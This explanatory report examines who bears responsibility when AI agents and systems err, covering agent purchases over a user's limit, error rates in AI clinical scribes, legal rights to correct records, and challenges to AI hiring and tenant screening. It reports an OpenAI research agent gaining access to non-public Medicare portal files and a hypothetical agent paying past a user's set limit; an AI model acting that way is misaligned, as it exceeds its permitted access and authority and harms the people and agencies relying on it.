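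In the EU, agents already make real purchases under the existing requirement for strong customer authentication. TinyFish reports that more than 30 European card issuers took part in a Visa programme with four merchants in July 2026. Visa says each payment was linked to a verified user and their explicit instruction. This link helps show that no stranger was involved, but the agent may still have misread the instruction.

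On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would be the first EU law written for agents that make contracts on consumers' behalf. When a consumer first used an agent, she would choose whether it must ask her before every purchase, only before purchases that meet criteria she sets, or never. She could change the setting at any time, and she would keep her consumer rights even if she chose "never". The Commission would investigate large cross-border cases itself, and fines in those cases could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

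A record of her setting would help in a dispute. If she had required confirmation above $800 and the operator could not show that she had confirmed the sofa, the breach would be clear. But Chargeflow notes that the proposal does not cover financial services and leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so the proposal alone would not decide who pays. Under the civil-law rule that Rida described, the $1,200 purchase would generally not bind her unless the agent appeared to have authority. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

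### Who should bear the loss

At the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, which runs payment systems for US banks, bankers and lawyers debated who should pay when an AI agent exceeds a shopper's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

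One argument for leaving the loss with the user is that she chose the agent, set its limits and enjoys the convenience. If others always paid, she would have less reason to give clear instructions, and she could claim that any purchase she regretted was the agent's mistake. This argument is reasonable when she asks for "something nice" and dislikes the result. It is much weaker for the sofa, because she set a clear limit and had no practical way to stop the agent from ignoring it.

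Merchants often bear the loss already, since a successful credit card dispute usually takes the money back from the shop. A shop can reduce disputes by displaying its terms clearly and accepting returns. But it cannot check an order against the customer's instructions if it never received them, and it may have delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Goodwin points out that large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk to the agent's operator, while small ones often lack the bargaining power. A payment processor may also drop a shop that has too many chargebacks, even if an agent's mistakes caused them.

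Banks can spread losses over millions of customers and already do so for fraud. Worldpay, a payment processor, takes the view in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that when an agent authenticates properly, the card issuer generally carries the fraud risk under existing rules. But a bank can't judge an agent's mistakes well unless it receives the limits the user set. If it had to refund those mistakes anyway, it might refuse payments by agents. Goodwin notes that banks may restrict or prohibit the use of their cards for this purpose.

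The operator can do the most to prevent mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 2% of small purchases wrong and each mistake costs $5 in return postage:

expected cost = 0.02 × $5 = $0.10 per purchase

An operator that paid for every mistake would spend $100,000 over a million purchases, and halving the error rate would save it $50,000. A user who bore the losses herself would lose about $4 a year on 40 purchases, which is too little to justify studying how the agent works, and she could not fix it anyway. When a mistake costs $400 that nobody can recover, the same error rate costs an average of $8 per purchase. An operator that had to pay would have good reason to ask the user first for these purchases.

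Operators could reply that they cannot foresee every unstated wish, and that users would pay for this cover through higher fees. Those are good reasons to hold an operator liable only when it breaks an instruction it received or ignores a condition that any sensible buyer would apply. They don't justify charging the user $1,200 because the operator's software ignored her limit. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in September 2026 against companies using agents to avoid blame, though he also said it was not the time for new laws about agents.

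The user should not have to wait for a refund while companies argue over fault. Her bank could refund her and then recover the money from the operator or the shop. Card disputes already work much like this between banks and merchants, but agent operators would have to agree to take part or be required to by law.

### What to put in a dispute file

A user who wants to dispute a purchase should notify the shop, the operator and her bank at once, even if she has little evidence yet, because the deadlines could pass while she gathers it. She can then assemble a file that connects her request to the charge.

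| Item | Who usually has it | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The request in her own words, with the date and time | The operator; the user if she saved it | What she wanted |
| The limits the agent worked from, including their expiry date and any later changes | The operator; the shop or wallet if there was a mandate | Whether the agent exceeded its permission |
| The approval screen as she saw it, and how she confirmed | The operator or the wallet | Whether she agreed to this purchase |
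| The identity of the agent and the card or token it used | The operator, the card network and the bank | Whether a stranger was involved |
| The options the agent considered and the assumptions it made | The operator | Whether it chose badly |
| The shop's description, final cart, price and terms on the day | The shop | What the shop promised |
| The receipt, delivery record, photographs and any attempt to return the goods | The shop and the user | Whether the goods arrived, and whether she accepted them |
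| The dates on which she complained and withdrew the agent's access | The user, the bank and the operator | Whether she met the deadlines |

Existing dispute files have no place for several of these items. According to TinyFish, the card networks' public guides include no field for the contents of a mandate and no category of evidence for how the agent interpreted its limits. Until the guides add these, the user can attach the records to her complaint and point out the relevant line, since a bank employee is unlikely to read 40 pages of agent logs.

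For repeated purchases, the file must show the permission that applied on the day of the charge. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, a trade article, describes the difficulty of doing this when a customer has changed her instruction or withdrawn the agent's authority between payments. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework in September 2026 on how companies should interpret a customer's permission over time.

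The operator has to save most of this evidence before anyone complains. The Paypers reports that Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services, advises companies to document permission when the user gives it and to log the agent's behaviour throughout the purchase. The company profits from such advice, but the advice is sound because nobody can recover an approval screen that the operator never saved. Goodwin adds that a ticked box is not enough and the record should show what the consumer reviewed, when she authorised it and under what conditions.

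In the sofa case, the log entries for the user's request, the operator's recorded limit and the agent's payment would probably show where the fault occurred. If she asked for $800 and the operator recorded a limit of $1,200, the operator's software made the error when it turned her request into a limit. If the operator recorded $800 and the agent paid $1,200 anyway, the agent broke the limit and no later check stopped it. If she asked for $1,200, the mistake was hers, and she should ask the shop about a return.

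## Finding and correcting errors in records

A wrong entry in a record is harder to notice and undo than a wrong payment. The buyer of the $1,200 sofa could see the charge on her card statement, and a refund would have corrected the error. The woman whose agent added a second adult to her benefits file gets no monthly statement of what is in it. By the time her payment drops, the agency may have sent her household details to a housing office, which will treat them as fact in its own decisions. Correcting the agency's file does not change the housing office's copy.

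AI can introduce errors when it writes records, summarises them or changes them for a user. An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. If it gets a dose wrong, the mistake goes into the original record, and there may be no earlier version to compare it with. A system that summarises a patient's chart can introduce errors even when the chart is correct. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians, describes a summary that changed the severity of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". Anyone who opens the chart can catch that, but a doctor who copies the summary into a referral letter creates a second, incorrect record. When an agent changes a record for a user, its mistake can look like the user's own statement, as in the benefits case.

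AI systems also copy other people's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 errors into its notes and the other 12. Ten of the interpreter's errors garbled the patient's words, and one scribe repeated eight of these while the other repeated all ten. A later reader would think the patient had made the garbled statements.

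### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

Three recent studies measured how often AI scribes make mistakes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a live pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors rated drafts from their own visits in July and August 2024. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) played eight consultations performed by actors to seven products and compared each summary with a transcript. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products, mostly in August 2026. An AI model searched each note for possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute each error it found.

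| Study | Notes | Errors | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | 18% of notes left something out, and 11.5% contained invented information | 5.3% of notes had an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it |
| Draper and colleagues | 56 | 83.8% of errors were omissions | Doctors rated 18.8% of invented statements and 5.3% of omissions as severe |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | 31.3% of notes had at least one verified error | 476 of 617 graded findings could plausibly change care or affect safety |

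An invented statement is more likely to be dangerous than an omission, but omissions do more damage overall because they are much more common. Out of 1,000 errors like those Draper and colleagues found, about 44 would be severe omissions and about 29 would be severe inventions or inaccuracies.

Many of the errors read like ordinary medical prose. Two of the products that Fox and colleagues tested included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In a different consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed the suggestion to a wrist brace, but notes from two products recorded the splint as fitted.

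The share of notes found to have errors depends heavily on who counts the errors and by what standard. Taylor's doctors relied on their memory of the visit and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the rating form, so they probably missed some errors. Fox and colleagues searched every note 12 times. They also had the same AI model review a sample of suspected errors, and it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital comparing two scribes therefore needs to know how each company counted errors.

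Fox and colleagues used the strict standard for their main results. A doctor among the authors agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But the two were also shown 13 suspected errors that the panel had rejected and judged all 13 genuine, so they may have been inclined to agree. Some errors would be rarer in a real clinic, where the scribe might have the patient's name and the date from the existing record. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with errors from 31.3% to 24.8%. Omissions affected 15.4% of notes in the study, close to the 18% in the live pilot.

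None of this shows that doctors write better notes themselves. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), used AI to check 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Scribes may also help doctors. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 physicians, burnout scores improved by about 7% among scribe users compared with the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors in the trial also reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies and one mild safety event.

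### How carefully clinicians check the drafts

Hospitals rely on the doctor who signs the note to catch its errors. Most clinicians do change the AI drafts. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), only four of 207 clinicians accepted them almost unchanged. Doctors in the Davis pilot left 14.9% of drafts unedited, but they were not necessarily careless, since they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated.

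Many of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes concern facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes that clinicians had edited. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, and 27.3% involved medication. These figures don't include errors that the clinicians missed.

A test with known errors can show what reviewers miss. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and 75% of participants considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous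 drafts on average. Doctors might do better with AI-drafted visit notes, because they took part in the conversation, but they may sign a note hours later, after seeing many other patients.

A second AI model can check the note against the transcript, but it has trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether a checking model gave the flawed note a lower score. Eight designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Random guessing would achieve 50%. The researchers think this is because a model asked whether anything is missing has no text to examine.

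The model performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Because it missed most of the notes with omissions, it cannot replace a doctor's review.

The patient also took part in the conversation, and she may be the only other person who can spot an invented allergy. Showing her the note soon after the visit would let her check it while she still remembers what she said.

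### From a suspected error to a corrected entry

People can't dispute an entry they don't know about. An agency could message the user whenever an agent changes her file, showing each field's old and new values. The benefits confirmation mentioned only the address. A message showing "adults in household: changed from 1 to 2" would have exposed the error the same day. Her brother would need his own message, since the entry also affects his claim.

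Notice can take months even when an AI company knows its agent did something wrong. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 35 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks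 Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. If an agent had changed one, the patient could not have disputed the change during the 83 days before the agency was told, unless she found it herself. Faster detection could have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI recorded the incident. The other 29 days passed after OpenAI had recorded it, and a legal deadline for telling the agency would have addressed that delay.

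Anyone who suspects an error needs to know where the entry came from. The benefits file lists the woman as the source of the information about a second adult. If the entry were instead labeled "entered by agent, based on an email from her brother", a caseworker could find the mistake in minutes. A clinical note should likewise distinguish what the patient said from what the doctor observed.

The record-keeper should then mark the entry as disputed, before anyone has decided who is right, so that other offices know to check it before relying on it. Someone could abuse this by disputing a genuine debt just to delay a decision, but they would gain little if the mark prompted a check without blocking the decision.

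A person who did not make the entry should review it, using evidence beyond the entry. Running the same AI on the same email again would therefore not be enough. The reviewer could ask the woman and her brother who lives in the household.

A corrected record should keep the old entry, marked as wrong, because someone who challenges an earlier decision has to show what the office believed at the time. A tamper-evident log can preserve both versions. The record-keeper also has to tell everyone who received the old entry, which is possible only if it kept a list of them.

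### Three legal rights to correction

The law requires some of these steps, but which ones depends on who holds the record. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that compile reports about people for lenders, landlords, employers and others. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets patients ask health-care providers and insurers to amend their records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have almost any organisation correct inaccurate personal data it holds about them.

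| | Fair Credit Reporting Act | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days, or 45 in some cases | 60 days, with one extension of up to 30 | One month, with an extension of up to two for complex requests |
| Burden of proof | The company must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify | The provider may ask for a reason, and may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete | The organisation is responsible for accuracy, but may ask for reasonable evidence of an error |
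| Marking the dispute | If the investigation does not settle the matter, she can add a short statement to the file | If the provider refuses, she can add a statement of disagreement that accompanies later disclosures of the disputed information | She can have use of the data restricted while the organisation checks it |
| Passing on the correction | On request, to recipients she names from the past six months, or two years for employment reports | To people she names who need it, and to others the provider knows may rely on the old version to her detriment | To every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

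The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is gone. Suppose a patient disputes a note that she reported an aspirin allergy, and nobody can establish whether she did. If the Fair Credit Reporting Act applied to medical notes, the provider would have to delete the entry because nobody could verify it. Under HIPAA, the provider can keep the entry and attach her objection, which seems harsh on her. But deleting a real allergy could kill someone, so for medical facts, prominently marking the entry as disputed may be safer than deleting it automatically. Deleting an unverified debt, by contrast, puts nobody's health at risk.

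The GDPR limits the proof an organisation can demand before correcting a record. In a March 2025 case about the gender recorded for a refugee, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities may require the evidence reasonably needed to show an error but may not insist on proof of surgery.

HIPAA also allows a provider to refuse an amendment because someone else created the information, unless that source is no longer available to make the change. The patient must then go to the source, which is reasonable if she can identify it. She may also struggle to find out who else received the error. HIPAA lets her request a list of disclosures, but the list can leave out those made for treatment, payment or the provider's own operations, the ones most likely to have spread a clinical error.

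In the United States, neither law generally gives the woman in the benefits case a right to correct the agency's own file, so she would depend on the agency's procedures. In the EU, she could use the GDPR to seek a correction, and so could her brother, because a statement that he lives in her household is also personal data about him.

### One wrong income figure and three recipients

Suppose a company sells reports on people's incomes and uses AI to read their payslips. A woman earns $2,400 a month, but one payslip includes a one-off bonus of $1,500. The AI records her monthly income as $3,900. The company sends that figure to a benefits agency in March, a lender in July and a hospital in September. She disputes it on 1 October, and the company corrects it on 31 October, just within the 30-day limit.

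| Recipient | What it did with the figure | Company's duty to pass on the correction in the US | The same duty under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency (March) | Reduced her payments | None, because it received the report more than six months earlier | Yes |
| Lender (July) | Offered a larger loan than she can afford | Yes, if she asks | Yes |
| Hospital (September) | Refused a discount on her bill | Yes, if she asks | Yes |

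The benefits agency caused the longest-running loss, yet it is the one recipient that the US company need not contact. If the agency takes away 30 cents for every extra dollar of income, the error costs her:

0.30 × $1,500 = $450 a month

That adds up to $3,150 from April to October. The company's correction does not repay any of it. She has to take the corrected report to the agency herself and ask for a new calculation. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a list of those who obtained reports about her in the past year, or in the past two years if for employment, so she can find out that the agency received the figure.

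The hospital may change its copy when it hears from the company, but it also has to reconsider the discount. The lender's mistake is easy to overlook because it seemed to help her. She might have accepted the loan offer without question and discovered the problem only when she could not make the payments.

The error could also come back if the company's AI reads the same payslip again in November and restores the $3,900. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies to have reasonable procedures to keep deleted information from reappearing. They may restore it only if the source certifies that it is complete and accurate, and they must then notify the consumer. In this case, certification by the employer would not be enough, because the payslip was accurate and the AI misread it. The company should fix how its AI reads payslips and look for other customers whose bonuses it counted as monthly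 pay.

### When courts presume that the computer is right

A wrong record can do far more damage when the person it describes has to prove that the computer made a mistake. In the United Kingdom, the Post Office prosecuted many of its subpostmasters, who run local branches, because its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. Many subpostmasters went to prison for theft or false accounting.

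Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts a phone bill or a bank statement. But a subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall could usually see only the wrong total, because the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the technical records that might have explained it.

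Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to prevent subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. The magazine had published seven of their stories in 2009, but the High Court did not rule until 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament passed a law in 2024 quashing hundreds of convictions, but other cases remain unresolved. The UK's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over alleged benefits fraud, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes complaints in July about the slow review of those cases.

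In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether prosecutors should have to prove that software was working before a court accepts its output. The law appears not to have changed since. The ministry warned that such a rule could slow prosecutions with large amounts of digital evidence, and that it would not stop a prosecutor from deliberately withholding evidence, as happened in the Post Office cases. A narrower rule could reduce the delay by requiring proof only when the defendant disputes the record and has a plausible reason.

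Proof that the software was working would also be less useful when AI writes the records. Horizon's shortfalls came from bugs that an engineer could, in principle, find and reproduce. An AI scribe that records an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy may have no bug, because language models sometimes invent things in normal operation. A court would need evidence about that entry, such as the recording of the consultation. If the hospital had deleted the recording once the doctor signed the note, the patient would have only her memory as evidence against the record.

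## Challenging an AI screening decision

Correcting a record does not reopen a decision already made from it. The screener read the job applicant's last job as ending in 2019, when it ended in 2024. She could have the date corrected and still not get an interview. To overturn the rejection, she needs quite a lot from the employer and the screener's operator.

| What she needs | What it would mean in her case |
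|---|---|
| Notice that a system decided | The rejection mentions that software ranked her |
| Reasons specific enough to dispute | "No work since 2019" instead of "insufficient recent experience" |
| Access to the data | The CV as the software read it |
| A reviewer able to overturn the result | A recruiter who may ignore the ranking |
| A deadline | An answer before someone else gets the job |
| A remedy | An interview |
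| A route from her case to the system | The operator repairs the date reader and screens the affected CVs again |

If one safeguard is missing, the others can be useless. An applicant who isn't told that software ranked her has no reason to ask how it read her CV. A recruiter who agrees with her after the job has been filled can only apologise.

### Appeals and systems built for disputes

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on rules set for whole systems before anyone uses them. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions. They model it on due process, the principle that people should have notice and a hearing before an authority takes something from them. This right would cover individual mistakes that an audit can miss, such as the misread date.

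Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics and found that most treated contesting as something that happens after a decision, as an appeal does. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, want designers to plan for disputes from the start, and use a definition of contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". A screener built this way might show applicants how it had interpreted their CVs and let them fix mistakes before it ranked anyone, which would be cheaper than an appeal. But the design framework behind the definition is still a proposal, and Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated it and that it gives practitioners few examples to work from.

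Some critics think explanations alone are not enough. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concentrates on what a person needs to get a decision reversed. An applicant who is told "You would have passed with two more years of recent experience" learns how to do better next time, but has no ground for saying that this decision was wrong. Telling her "We read your last job as ending in 2019" lets her challenge the decision if the date is wrong.

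Another objection is that human review may make decisions worse. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want a human in the loop when there is significant evidence that automation works well in health care, finance and other high-stakes fields. She has a point about routine second-guessing, since a reviewer who overrides a good system on a hunch will add errors. The objection is weaker when someone requests a review because of a particular mistake and the reviewer has information the system lacked or misread.

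### Jobs, flats, loans and medical treatment

What a refused person can do in the United States depends heavily on what she was refused.

| Refusal | What she usually receives | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Often a short rejection without reasons | The employer, if it chooses to |
| Flat | If the landlord relied on a screening company's report, a notice naming the company and a right to dispute the report | The landlord, if it chooses to |
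| Loan | The main reasons, at once or on request | The lender, if it chooses to |
| Medical treatment under private insurance | Written reasons and instructions for appealing | The insurer, and then in many cases an independent reviewer whose decision binds it |

Of the four applicants, only the patient can take the decision to an outside reviewer who can change it. The borrower gets a better explanation than the job applicant, but a lender that has stated its reasons correctly does not have to reconsider the decision. A tenant who successfully disputes the screening report may still be refused the flat.

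A management company refused to rent a flat to Mary Louis, a tenant in Massachusetts, after she received a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She offered evidence that she had paid her rent on time for years, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She and other tenants sued. In a settlement approved in 2024, years too late for Louis to get the flat, SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to restrict its scoring of applicants who use housing vouchers, though it admitted no wrongdoing.

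### Blocked calls and messages

A caller blocked by an AI assistant may have nobody to appeal to. Suppose a clinic rings a patient to bring forward her appointment, and the assistant on her phone misclassifies the call as a sales call and hangs up. The clinic is not a customer of the company that runs the assistant, and does not know which assistant she uses. It cannot tell whether the assistant blocked the call or the patient ignored it, and she does not know that anyone rang.

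Laws on automated decisions tend not to cover the screening of calls and messages. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law that gives people rights when software influences important decisions about them, expressly excludes spam and robocall filtering. US telephone companies that block calls must notify the caller's network of the block and provide a contact for complaints. Those rules were written for telephone companies, so they probably don't cover an assistant that someone installs on her own phone.

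The usual requirements also need adjusting. Detailed reasons would help fraudsters get through, so the caller should perhaps learn only that software declined the call. The remedy cannot be a right to be heard, because the patient is free to ignore anyone she likes. The operator can instead give her a list of blocked calls, and let an organisation that proves its identity ask to have a false "spam" label removed. She would then decide whether to answer the clinic.

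### The case against Workday

The biggest test of whether applicants can challenge an AI screener together is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in February 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that use Workday's hiring software. He was given no notice that a machine might be screening him, but he began to suspect it when a rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

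Mobley and three other plaintiffs allege disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantages certain groups, whether or not anyone intended it. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let their claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law an operator can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, so its liability does not depend on the employer's. The ruling also covers applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in California. Lin decided only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue.

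The dispute is now about whether the plaintiffs can sue Workday as a group. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they say Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed classes and to break up a separate age-discrimination group that more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions, that the three features at issue came from two different companies, and that each employer switches them on and configures them separately. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

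One of Workday's arguments shows why notice matters. To belong to the age group, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the AI features, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. That may be true, but Workday and the employers hold the evidence, so applicants are poorly placed to supply it. If every rejection had mentioned the software, each of the 15,000 would know whether she belonged to the group.

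Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is limited evidence about the software's effect, because most applications end in rejection or silence anywhere. The useful comparison is between the rates for older and younger applicants, with and without the software. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has not made this comparison because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages.

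Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026), in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, discuss two recent decisions and conclude that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without any court deciding whether the employer used AI. The person who sued can therefore lose without ever learning whether AI was used.

### The case against Eightfold

In January 2026, two applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, they claim that the company's profiles and scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This claim does not require them to show discrimination. Under the Act, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give her a copy and time to respond.

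If the claim succeeds, the misread date could be found before the rejection. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* notes that employers already follow this procedure for background checks, which come after a job offer, but the software that screens out most candidates runs weeks earlier and sends no such notice. Eightfold's request to dismiss the case became ready for decision on 9 July 2026, and the court had not ruled when the article appeared.

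Eightfold denies the claims. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that the company told Reuters it uses only information from candidates and employers and does not scrape social media. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that selling software in which employers store data does not make a company a reporting agency, and that legislators should settle the matter. That argument fits a plain database better than a product that scores people. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance saying such scores were likely to be consumer reports, but it has since withdrawn that guidance.

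Even after a win, an applicant would find it much harder to prove that a prediction of how well she would do the job is "inaccurate" than to prove that a date is wrong. The Act also does not make companies pay for every error. National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely on Official* describes a June 2026 ruling about a background check that attributed a man's speeding conviction to his twin brother. The company was not liable because it had reasonably relied on a state court's website that mixed up the twins.

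### Rights to review and explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The obvious way to avoid these rules is to have a person click "reject" after the software has decided.

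The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an operator that scores CVs may be making automated decisions if employers hardly ever interview anyone below the cut-off. A rejected applicant would struggle to establish alone whether employers do this.

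In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could follow, which of her data the system used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation and decides what she can see.

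Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions but gives people only a right to an explanation. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask what part a high-risk AI system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a person made it. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but not private tenancy. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were postponed to December 2027, and the right to an explanation is unlikely to help many people before then because it depends on a system counting as high-risk. A job applicant who wants the decision changed needs another law or a willing employer.

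### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements that were removed, including the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and the yearly impact assessment. The new law focuses more on individual refusals. From 1 January 2027, it applies to decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits.

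A company must give notice that it uses an AI screening system, and a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of refusing someone, it must describe the system's role in plain language and explain how to ask for more information, including the software's name and version and the sources of personal data. The person refused can then have wrong data corrected and request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

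The applicant whose details were misread would do fairly well under these rules. She could ask for her data, find the wrong year and have it corrected. She could not demand that the employer correct her score of 61 points, because the law exempts scores, predictions and opinions from correction. To get a new decision, she would depend on the review, which the employer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The provision sets no deadline for completing it.

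The size of that exception will depend on the state's detailed rules, adopted on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that companies should weigh the potential harm to the person against the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must support its decision with specific evidence. An employer with 5,000 rejected applicants might be able to justify not rereading every CV, but would find it harder to justify ignoring the one applicant who has shown that a date is wrong.

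The law is weakest on enforcement. Only the attorney general can bring a case, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem, and a federal court order currently stops the attorney general from starting one.

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Software alone makes the decision, or produces a score on which the decision strongly depends | The decision rests on a high-risk system's output | The software materially influences the decision |
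| What the person gets | Human intervention and a chance to contest | An explanation | Notice, an explanation, data correction and human review |
| Main limit | Real human involvement takes a decision outside it | No right to a new decision | Review only where commercially reasonable |

### What New York City's bias audits found

New York City took another approach in 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audits report an impact ratio:

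impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a screener passes 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though not as proof of discrimination. The ratio is weaker evidence when it is based on fewer people.

| People in each group | Women and men who passed | Impact ratio | Plausible range (95%) | How often chance alone gives a gap this large |
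|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 and 60 | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.94 | About 2% of the time |
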